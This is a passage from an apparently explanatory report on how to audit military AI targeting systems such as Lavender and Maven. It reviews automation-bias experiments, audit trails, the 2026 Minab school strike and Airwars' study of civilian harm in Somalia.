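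The second round was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. In the blurred rifle clips, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label, but with 27 trainees the gap could be due to chance. Trainees complained that nothing felt urgent, and the short clips did not tire them. The article by Dobos and colleagues reports the same 81 trainees, so it does not confirm the result independently.

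### Experiments with American cadets and Israeli soldiers

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias more directly. They compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger from the general public in nine countries, all of whom had attended university. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw advice, sometimes wrong, that was presented as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Each person judged ten aircraft and got no advice in some rounds.

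In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These trials seem to include rounds in which the advice was right, when nobody could make this error. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. An auditor needs the second pair of figures, because they show how often people follow the AI when it is wrong.

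Both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues count this as algorithm aversion, but the figure is hard to interpret because they counted people as following the advice only if they switched to it. People whose first answer was already right therefore appear to count as having rejected it.

The most useful result for auditors is that cadets changed their answers more often when they read that their adviser had undergone extensive testing. They did so in 8.5 per cent of cases, compared with 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was human or a machine made almost no difference. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible, but a headquarters that announces a good test result may cause its officers to check recommendations less, as reportedly happened after the sample check of Lavender.

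Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' lower error rate, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task before receiving any advice, answering 77 per cent of practice rounds correctly compared with the civilians' 52 per cent. The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The design could not detect omission errors.

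*Black Box Warfare* (2026) is the closest experiment to real targeting. Its abstract, which Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes a replica of a real targeting system and two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. The team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations, but he is right that lawyers and ethicists have often assumed automation bias in targeting without testing for it.

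The result does not show how well soldiers check proposals, because an officer can approve fewer of a machine's proposals than of a colleague's and still examine none of them. Researchers could measure checking only by including proposals they knew to be wrong and counting how many the officers caught. More detailed information removed the difference between human and machine, but whether that is an improvement or a danger depends on whether the extra approvals went to lawful targets. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which overly simple or overly demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely. An auditor who recommends adding explanations to a screen should therefore measure the share of errors users catch before and after the change.

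### Twenty seconds for each Lavender target

Intelligence officers described a very different process from these experiments to +972 Magazine. They said they spent about 20 seconds on each strike. According to Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), they used that time to make sure that the person Lavender had marked was male. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp". This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a militant's brother, a man with the same name or a male civil servant.

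The army replied that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of targets, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the account, writing in a footnote that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They cite a later Washington Post investigation but give no review times. The 20-second figure comes from unnamed officers, and the army's reply does not include one. The system's logs, if the army kept them, could show who is right.

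An Israeli intelligence officer had earlier told Middle East Eye that it was "not feasible at all" for a person to review every AI-generated target in Gaza, according to The Conversation. This is doubtful for Lavender, which reportedly marked 37,000 people. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 6,200 hours, or ten eight-hour days for 77 officers. Ten minutes might not be enough to verify a person's identity, but it is 30 times as long as the reported 20-second check.

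### Whether approval shows control

Armed forces often answer worries about targeting software by saying that a person makes the decision. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, wrote that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. The US directive on autonomous weapons likewise requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that only recommends targets.

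In September 2026, witnesses at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* hearing told members of the US Congress that this was not enough. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, according to Military Times. She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She wanted tests to include realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt a system. She offered an argument rather than measurements, but the invented exercise supports her reasoning, since the hasty team pressed the button 990 times and missed 30 errors.

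Others object that the time a commander takes to decide doesn't show how good the judgement was, because good judgement can be very quick. The commission opened its hearing with the story of Nick Ellison, an army squad leader in Iraq in 2004, who met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A log would have recorded a decision that took a few seconds.

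People may also have exercised judgement long before the final approval. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, another witness, pointed to the rules that commanders set in advance, such as how much civilian harm they will accept. Bode similarly argues that design, testing and data preparation all shape a decision, so attention to the last step distracts from the earlier ones. Mimran, an expert on law and military technology who took part in Israeli deliberations, told SIGNAL Media that after a system locates a target, a team of experts weighs the intelligence, the risks, the military gain and the legality of the attack. If so, a commander's brief approval may follow hours of work.

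These are good reasons not to judge an officer by the last click, particularly since blame tends to fall on the last person to approve. But timings can still be useful. Ellison could see the man's face, whereas an officer with a list sees only what the software and its sources supply. Rules that commanders set in advance cannot show whether a particular phone still belongs to a particular militant, so somebody has to check that for each target, which takes time.

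An auditor should therefore consider all the checks people made on a target before drawing a conclusion from the final approval. A commander who approves a strike in 20 seconds may have judged it well if analysts spent two hours on the building that morning. If nobody had opened the evidence before the approval, the target received only 20 seconds of review.

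## Reconstructing a single strike from the records

After a strike on the wrong building, investigators need to know how that particular decision was made, which an average error rate cannot show. They need an audit trail, the stored record of the data, model version, output and human actions behind a decision. If the trail is complete, they can try to replay the decision by running the same software on the same data and checking whether it makes the same recommendation. They can then trace that recommendation through everyone who handled it.

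### What the audit trail must hold

Suppose a missile has hit the bakery in the invented city. The table lists what investigators would look for in the headquarters' records.

| Record | What it would hold for the bakery | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source data with dates | Drone video, intercepted signals, the database entry and the date of the picture behind it | Was the information out of date, or wrong from the start? |
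| Model version | The exact software and learned weights in use that day | Did the version that passed the audit make this mistake, or did an update cause it? |
| Settings | The threshold, any daily quota, the standing instructions to a language model | Did the software fail, or did somebody loosen it? |
| Output and confidence | "Supply depot", score 0.72, seventh on the list | Did the mistake come from the software or from a person who edited the list? |
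| What the user saw | The screen as displayed, with its images and warnings | Could the officer have noticed the mistake? |
| What the user did | Times, images opened, notes, approval or rejection | Did anybody check? |
| Legal advice | The facts given to the lawyer, the answer and the time | Did the lawyer approve this attack, or one described differently? |

A single missing record can lead investigators to blame the wrong cause. The bakery's score was 0.72. If the threshold had been 0.7 all month, the software behaved as its owner had approved. If somebody lowered it from 0.9 that morning because the list was short, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender, a human decision put the bakery on the list. The score is the same in both cases, so investigators can tell them apart only by checking the record of settings.

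Dates need particular care because one file can carry several, and the one that matters is when somebody last observed the place. Suppose a satellite photographed a building in 2018, an analyst classified it in 2020, a clerk copied the classification into another database in 2022, and the software read the entry last night. An officer who sees only the latest date will think the information is a day old.

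The software may also calculate more than it displays. If the model gave "depot" 0.72 and "shop" 0.25, but the screen showed only "depot", the officer could not see that the label was uncertain. Investigators who had the stored output but no copy of the screen would wrongly think that the officer had ignored the second label.

The audit trail also has to cover recommendations that nobody acted on. One officer might reject the bakery as a target on Monday, and a colleague might approve it on Tuesday after the software lists it again. Records of Tuesday's strike alone would omit the most important fact, that an officer at the headquarters had already rejected the target.

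Limited storage is not a good reason for gaps in the records. If each recommendation uses 50 megabytes of images and text, 5,000 recommendations a day come to about 90 terabytes a year, which fits on a few large disks. Full drone video takes far more space, but the headquarters could keep only the segments that the software used. It is harder to stop people from altering the records afterwards. One remedy is to send a copy of each entry to a separate office as soon as it is made, before anyone knows which strikes will go wrong.

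### Why a replay can fail

Even with full records, investigators may not be able to reproduce a model's answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same prompt differently, as Jensen and colleagues found. Suppose a model approved the strike on the bakery, but investigators who enter the same prompt get a warning. This would not show that the officer lied about the approval, because only the stored answer can show what the officer read.

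Repeating the prompt is still useful because it shows how typical the answer was. If the model approves the strike in 30 of 100 runs, other officers have probably received similar approvals, and the headquarters should search for them. If it never approves the strike, the original answer may have been a rare accident, since by the rule of three the true approval rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. Alternatively, the records may lack something that influenced the model.

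The system used in the strike may no longer exist. Companies withdraw old versions of commercial models, and a headquarters that rents one over a network has no copy of its own. The software around the model also changes. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that after the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Investigators who ran the school's file through Maven today might get a warning that nobody saw at the time. Correcting a false database entry after a strike also destroys evidence unless the database keeps earlier versions.

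Investigators can also reproduce a recommendation exactly without learning the reason for it. To look for the reason, they can remove one input at a time and see how the score changes. If the bakery's score falls from 0.72 to 0.30 without the night-time lorries but only to 0.70 without the phone signal, the lorries mattered more than the phone signal. This method can mislead when inputs overlap. If both the drone video and the satellite images show lorries, removing either one may leave the score almost unchanged, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the lorries played no part. Testing every combination of inputs would solve this, but 20 inputs have more than a million combinations.

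Investigators cannot rerun the officer's decision as it happened. A colleague who reviews the same screen in an inquiry will already suspect that something is wrong with it. Investigators can hide the bakery file among 50 ordinary ones, but, as in any exercise, they cannot recreate the pressure of war. They can ask the original officer, but people's memories of a crisis are unreliable, sometimes within days.

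### The Vincennes tapes

The classic example is the shooting down of Iran Air flight 655, mentioned earlier as a case of people rejecting a correct readout. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter that was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

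The ship's Aegis combat system had stored its data on tape. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the tapes with the crew's testimony. The tapes showed that the aircraft had climbed steadily since take-off and was transmitting a civilian identification code. Without them, the investigators would have relied far more on sailors whose accounts broadly agreed but were wrong.

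The tapes could not show why the sailors reported a descent that their own equipment contradicted. The investigators pointed to stress and to an unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack that the crew expected. This inference is reasonable, but the tapes could not record which figure each person had looked at. The display may have contributed, because it gave altitude as a number and a sailor had to compare successive numbers to see whether an aircraft was climbing. An auditor who tested only the radar's accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

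### What happened in Minab

In Minab, the information itself was reportedly wrong. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school during lessons. The Los Angeles Times reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Just Security, a law and policy forum, reports three impacts on the compound, the second of which hit the prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. Other estimates of the death toll reach nearly 200.

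The school stood on land that once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy base. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the two by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. According to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026), the school had a website full of information about its pupils and teachers, and online maps labelled it as a school.

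The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, still listed the building as part of the base. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that specialists designate targets years in advance, and that an entry may then go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike.

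At least one analyst noticed the change and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), wrote a remark about the site in 2019 in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years without updating the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the database, MIDB, as a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late, and the GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

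The school was in Maven under its old classification, and the system listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Just Security reports that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, then produced coordinates from the old data without checking them against current images.

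The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. It is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school. General Alexus Grynkewich, who heads the US European Command, told Congress on 12 March that "we do have a number of safeguards in the system", according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. An investigator with a full audit trail could identify which of those safeguards staff had applied to this building.

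### Whether people or AI were at fault

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which probably reflected a common human mistake. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign to argue that AI would probably not have made this error. By his account, analysts overlooked small changes in satellite pictures and public information about the school, whereas software can compare images pixel by pixel and search far more documents than people can. He also reported that the compound was probably on a list that Central Command had kept for years, which would mean that no AI system originally selected it.

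In September, officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

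These accounts are compatible. People created the false classification and failed to correct it, so Albergotti is right about where the error began. But officers had to choose the site and approve the attack. If they skipped a check because they believed Maven had done it, the software contributed to the deaths even though it worked as specified. Albergotti's point that AI could have spotted the school applies to software that has up-to-date images and instructions to look for changes. Maven was in use that day, and nobody has publicly reported a warning from it about the school.

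The disagreement persists partly because almost everything known about the decision comes from unnamed officials. Albergotti writes that reviewers who notice an anomaly would normally request a computer comparison of old and new images, but he could not establish whether anyone did. The Decoder found it unclear whether Central Command had begun target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. An audit trail would settle much of the disagreement, because either step would normally leave a dated entry. The legal file matters too, because a lawyer who read only that the building belonged to a naval base would have had little reason to object.

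### The unpublished investigation

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. On 5 March, Reuters reported that an initial internal inquiry had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Later that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command (Fox News, 2026). "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said.

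The Los Angeles Times reported that the investigation went to Central Command in April and was still under review there in June. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

In March, more than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how far the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran and whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack on the school as a war crime. On 13 July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week. More than 70 Democrats wrote again on 8 October. That month, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. *How Did AI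 Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?* (2026), the Iranian news agency ABNA's summary of a Newsweek analysis, reported that the Pentagon had still not announced the results about nine months into the war. In 1988, the Pentagon published a censored version of the Vincennes report within seven weeks.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, so the 30 days might never begin. In October the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing, although officials said it had been nearly finished for months. The committee could also receive the report without the public seeing it, although the Senate's draft contains its own language to compel release.

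Without waiting for the Pentagon, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. That finding depends on the duty to verify, so the records of what staff checked, and when, are the evidence that could best support or rebut it.

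### What a data audit could have caught

An auditor could have tested Maven thoroughly in January 2026 without finding anything wrong with the entry for the school. Planners wanted to cripple the Revolutionary Guard's navy, so software that recommended one of its facilities for the first day would be doing what they asked. The model's score, ranking and arithmetic could all have been correct for the entry it received.

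A model audit suits faults that originate in the software, whereas in Minab the software appears to have passed on a false classification that people had given it. ABNA also relays a CNN report that AI-generated intelligence had led the United States to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. If software invented or misread that evidence, testers could look for the same failure in other cases.

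A data audit checks how old a system's information is, where it came from and whether other records contradict it. For the school, an auditor would have compared the classification with recent satellite images, searched other intelligence tools for remarks about the site and looked up the address on a public map. Any of these steps could have exposed the error.

The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the walls and play markings were already there. Even these old images may have contradicted the label, if they were sharp enough and somebody looked. An auditor also cannot rely on the date of the last review. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019, and if each review put a new date on the uncorrected entry, it would have looked more trustworthy each time.

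A sample can easily miss a rare error, so the basic checks have to cover every entry. This is feasible if software does the first pass. Suppose the software flags every target that has no image from the past year, or that lies within 100 metres of a school, clinic or place of worship on a public map. If it flags 150 of 1,000 targets and a person spends half an hour on each, the work takes 75 hours, or about a day for ten people. Central Command had built up its list over years, so it could have run these checks before the last days of February.

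Public maps can be wrong too. They omit many buildings, and an opponent could label a barracks as a school. A person should therefore review any target that matches a protected site on the map, rather than the system removing it automatically. A target without a match should not count as verified.

The checks that Palantir has since added to Maven have already caught some anomalies, according to an unnamed person familiar with the work. How well they work is hard to judge without knowing how many anomalies they missed. Auditors could estimate the miss rate by labelling 50 known schools and clinics as military sites in a copy of the database and counting how many the checks flag.

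A data audit would still have missed the staff's mistaken belief that Maven was checking for stale information. Testers could have shown that it was not by changing the date on a file from 2026 to 2016 and seeing whether a warning appeared, but they would have had to ask the staff what they believed. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that users of such tools often develop understandings that differ from the contract terms. An auditor could give each officer a list of checks, ask which ones the software performs, and compare the answers with the contract.

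## Measuring civilian harm over many operations

Investigators who reconstruct a wrongful strike can learn what went wrong that day, but not whether the software has made such strikes more common. An impact audit tries to answer that question, and outsiders can attempt one too. It requires a count of the harm, a record of which strikes the software contributed to, and a comparison group of similar strikes carried out without it.

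### Finding a fair comparison

Suppose headquarters in the invented city uses its system for 100 strikes on depots outside the city and picks another 100 targets, in crowded streets, by hand. Civilians are harmed in 5 of the first 100 strikes and 20 of the second. The rate is four times lower with the software, but the whole difference may come from where the targets were. The comparison would instead make the software look worse than it is if staff used it only for urgent targets, which leave little time for checks by any method.

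Auditors can avoid this problem by comparing all strikes before the system arrived with all strikes afterwards. But other things that affect civilian harm may have changed at the same time. Statisticians call these confounders.

An army can make the comparison fairer by introducing the system in one area first. Suppose the northern districts get it in March and the southern districts in June. Before March, 10 in every 100 strikes harm civilians in the north and 12 in the south. From March to May, the figures are 18 and 17. Harm rose in the south without the system, perhaps because the army had loosened its rules, so the auditor subtracts the southern rise of 5 percentage points from the northern rise of 8 and attributes about 3 points to the system. This works only if harm would have risen equally in both areas without the system. Randomly choosing which planning teams get the system first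 would be better, because the teams would then differ only by chance.

### Project Maven in Somalia

The best-known attempt at an impact audit of a US targeting system had none of these advantages. In November 2026 Airwars, an organisation that documents civilian harm from military operations, published a study by Shabibi (2026), *Maven's dawn*, with the news site The Intercept. The study relies on Manson's reporting that US special forces at Baledogle airbase in Somalia received Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. The US military has not disclosed which strikes the software assisted, so the study compares all alleged US strikes that Airwars recorded in the two years before that month with those in the two years after. The counts come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept version, and the rates per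 strike and the changes below are calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This conclusion is narrower than his headlines. The Intercept version is called *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which suggests that AI caused the rise. According to Bot Mutiny, the article names other factors and concedes that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible".

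The article includes no response from the Pentagon. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but its reply, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, does not address the Somali figures.

### What else changed in Somalia

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the directive lowered the standard for strikes from near certainty to reasonable certainty that no civilians would be harmed. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, US forces had mostly been limited to attacking members of the armed group al-Shabaab whom they judged to be a threat to the United States. Afterwards they could kill anyone they deemed a member, with less coordination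 between agencies beforehand. The Intercept reported that lower-ranking officers could also approve strikes after the change, and that the military made more use of private contractors.

Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. The timing also points to the directive, since strikes began increasing before Maven arrived. Africa Command, the US headquarters for operations on the continent, counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). Maven was present for at most one month of 2017.

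How much harm to attribute to Maven depends mostly on what caused the extra strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths are attributable to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to the higher toll per strike. Maven's purpose was to find more targets faster, and The Intercept notes that the increase in strikes is consistent with that purpose. If Maven did cause the extra strikes, an auditor who reported only deaths per strike would leave out most of its effect. If the directive caused them, Maven could account for no more than about 19 deaths, unless something else was reducing harm at the same time.

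Maven could even have protected civilians in Somalia without this being visible in the figures. Suppose the looser rules raised deaths per strike by half, from 0.39 to 0.59, and Maven then cut them by 12 per cent. The result would be 0.52, the figure in the table. Somalia is therefore not evidence that the software saves lives or that it leads to more deaths.

An auditor could try to separate the two causes by looking only at strikes after the directive, so that the rules stay the same, and comparing those before Maven with those after it. But Maven came only about eight months after the directive. If there were 30 strikes in those months, and 4 of them harmed civilians, the true rate could be from about 5 to 30 per cent. That range includes the rates in both columns of the table.

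Chance could also explain the difference in the rates. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The difference between those shares is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of more than 5, so a gap of this size could easily appear even if nothing had changed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 14 to 20 per cent, auditors would need about 600 strikes in each period, but Airwars recorded 217 across both periods.

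With so few strikes, one disputed case can change the result. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* entry for 6 December 2017 describes how a vehicle carrying suspected al-Shabaab fighters exploded in a village, killing five to seven civilians. Airwars attributes the explosion to a likely US strike, but Africa Command denies any strike in the area that day. If the study counts this case in the later period, moving it to the earlier one would make deaths per strike 0.46 in the earlier period and 0.49 in the later, almost eliminating the rise. If the case is already in the earlier period, moving it to the later one would make the rise steeper.

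There may be unmeasured confounders, such as the time of day. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations, based on Airwars data, that linked strikes at night and in the early morning to especially high civilian losses. Suspects are easier to find at home at those hours, but their families are also more likely to be there. If a larger share of the Somali strikes took place at night after 2017, the civilian toll per strike would have risen whether or not anyone used Maven.

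### Who counts the dead

Even the total number of civilian deaths is disputed. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي* ("What happened in Jamaame?"), drawing on the Guardian, reports that Africa Command has acknowledged killing six civilians in all its years of operations in Somalia. Airwars has recorded 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170 civilians.

Part of the gap comes from who counts as a civilian. The Intercept (2019) reported that an internal document and an interview with a former special operations commander suggested Africa Command might be classifying every man of military age killed in its strikes as a combatant. Experts told The Intercept (2020) that the relaxed targeting standards could also lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. An auditor relying on official figures might then see harm fall after 2017 simply because the definition had changed. The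 result of the Lavender sample check similarly depended on what the checkers meant by "affiliation with Hamas".

Outside counts also have weaknesses. In 2019 Africa Command argued that al-Shabaab circulates old or doctored footage and coerces residents into making false claims. Knowing whose aircraft carried out a strike is also hard. A Guardian report reposted by Horn Diplomat cites a UN analysis of 74 air strikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, of which only 14 were "US supported". Nearly all of Airwars' earlier period falls within those dates, so misattributed strikes could have made its starting figures too high or too low. The count would also change if journalists and residents monitored the war more or less closely, even if the harm stayed the same.

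Airwars tries to handle the uncertainty by giving a minimum and a maximum for each incident, and the study uses the minimum. This protects it against exaggerated claims but does not make the two periods comparable. If Airwars missed half the deaths in the first period and a quarter in the second, the recorded toll would rise by half even if the real toll stayed the same.

Checking has since become harder. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025. A future study could still count strikes, but it would no longer have official figures to compare with Airwars' own.

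### The vehicle in Barisha

Outsiders have even less information about which strikes involved AI. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi recounts that a farm labourer named Barakat was in a vehicle about 300 metres away, on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm.

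The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. After an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. Until then, an outsider sorting US strikes by whether they used AI would have had no reason to count this one among those that did.

An audit of Maven's detections would probably have counted Barisha as a success, because the software correctly detected a vehicle. If the men were civilians, the error was in what people concluded from the detection. An impact audit would count the deaths, but auditors who didn't know about Maven would put them in the wrong group.

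Mistakes in sorting strikes by whether AI was used usually make a real difference in harm look smaller. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes with AI, of which 30 harm civilians, and 100 without it, of which 15 do. Outsiders know about only 60 of the AI strikes and count the other 40 as strikes without AI. They will calculate a rate of 30 per cent for the AI strikes and about 19 per cent for the others, which reduces the gap from 15 points to 11. This assumes that the known AI strikes are typical. If officials mostly mention AI when an operation has gone well, the known AI strikes will look safer than the hidden ones, and the comparison could even make AI look safer than no AI.

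The Pentagon could sort its strikes correctly if the audit trail for each one recorded whether Maven had found the target, ranked it or only displayed a map. But strikes without Maven are becoming rare. According to Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The total is easily large enough for statistical analysis, but there are hardly any strikes without Maven for comparison.

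### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

The US military has records that outsiders lack, and it had started to build a system for collecting them. In January 2022, after the New York Times reported that air strikes against Islamic State had killed far more civilians than officials had acknowledged, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm. The plan, published that August, contained 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025.

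The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported on 13 May 2026 that the department had not fully completed any of the plan's 11 objectives. By February 2025 it had mostly completed seven and partly completed four, although an appendix to the report lists six and five. In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the programme's hub for expertise. The Army secretary also proposed scrapping the plan and the instruction that put it into effect. By April 2026 the defence secretary had not announced a decision, but much of the work had already stopped.

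| Part of the programme | What it could help detect | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Data platform with standard incident reports | The same mistake recurring in different commands | The Army stopped funding it before its planned start on 1 October 2025 |
| Red teams, which independently challenge a plan | Misidentified targets, before an attack | The Army stopped funding the instructors |
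| Assessment cells in the commands | Whether a particular strike harmed civilians | Most commands had set them up, but few had practised using them, and many commands reassigned their specialist staff |
| Center of Excellence | Causes common to several incidents | It lost many staff and leaders but still operates |
| Steering committee of senior officials | Commands that were not doing the work | It held its last meeting in December 2024 |

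Searching for patterns is the kind of detection the department lost most completely. Suppose three commands each bomb one building in a year because an old database entry still lists it as military. Each may treat its case as an isolated mistake, but someone who could see all three reports in the same format would have reason to search the database for other outdated entries. Staff can still investigate a single incident without the platform, as they have in Minab. The loss of red teams matters earlier, because their job was to question a target while there was still time to call off the attack.

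The audit system was not yet working when the cuts came. User testing had shown that the data platform was still unusable. The steering committee tracked progress with a tool that relied on the commands' own reports, and an official told the inspector general that the tool's data were incomplete and inaccurate. Guidance for the assessment cells lacked minimum standards, such as a list of questions that every assessment should answer. Even a finished platform would have helped auditors of AI only if staff recorded the software's part in each strike. However, the department had been developing a common format for reporting harm and a trained staff to assess it, which are the two things an impact audit most needs from insiders.

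The inspector general recommended that the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, work with the centre to give commands sample guidance and training on topics such as cognitive bias and the positive identification of targets. The inspector general also recommended that the deputy policy chief draw up a plan for complying with two federal laws, one requiring a policy on civilian casualties and the other requiring the department to run the centre.

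Elbridge Colby, the department's policy chief, partly agreed with the second recommendation but rejected the need for a plan. He argued that the department met its obligations because it had named a responsible official and still ran the centre with full-time staff. He also wanted the centre and the policy to reflect the current leadership's priorities. The inspector general answered that naming an official is not enough, because the law requires that official to oversee compliance. The Joint Staff partly agreed with the first recommendation but objected to the word "expedite", arguing that hurrying its process for learning lessons could lower the quality. It also disputed several findings but, according to the inspector general, supplied no new evidence. The inspector general lists both recommendations as unresolved.

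### Auditing strikes that nobody complained about

Most investigations of civilian harm start with an allegation, so they depend on somebody surviving, knowing whom to contact and being believed. Africa Command's document for 2018 lists 14 allegations in Somalia, two of which the command judged credible. The command carried out 47 strikes there that year. Even if each allegation concerned a different strike, 33 strikes drew none, and the list doesn't show whether those strikes harmed civilians.

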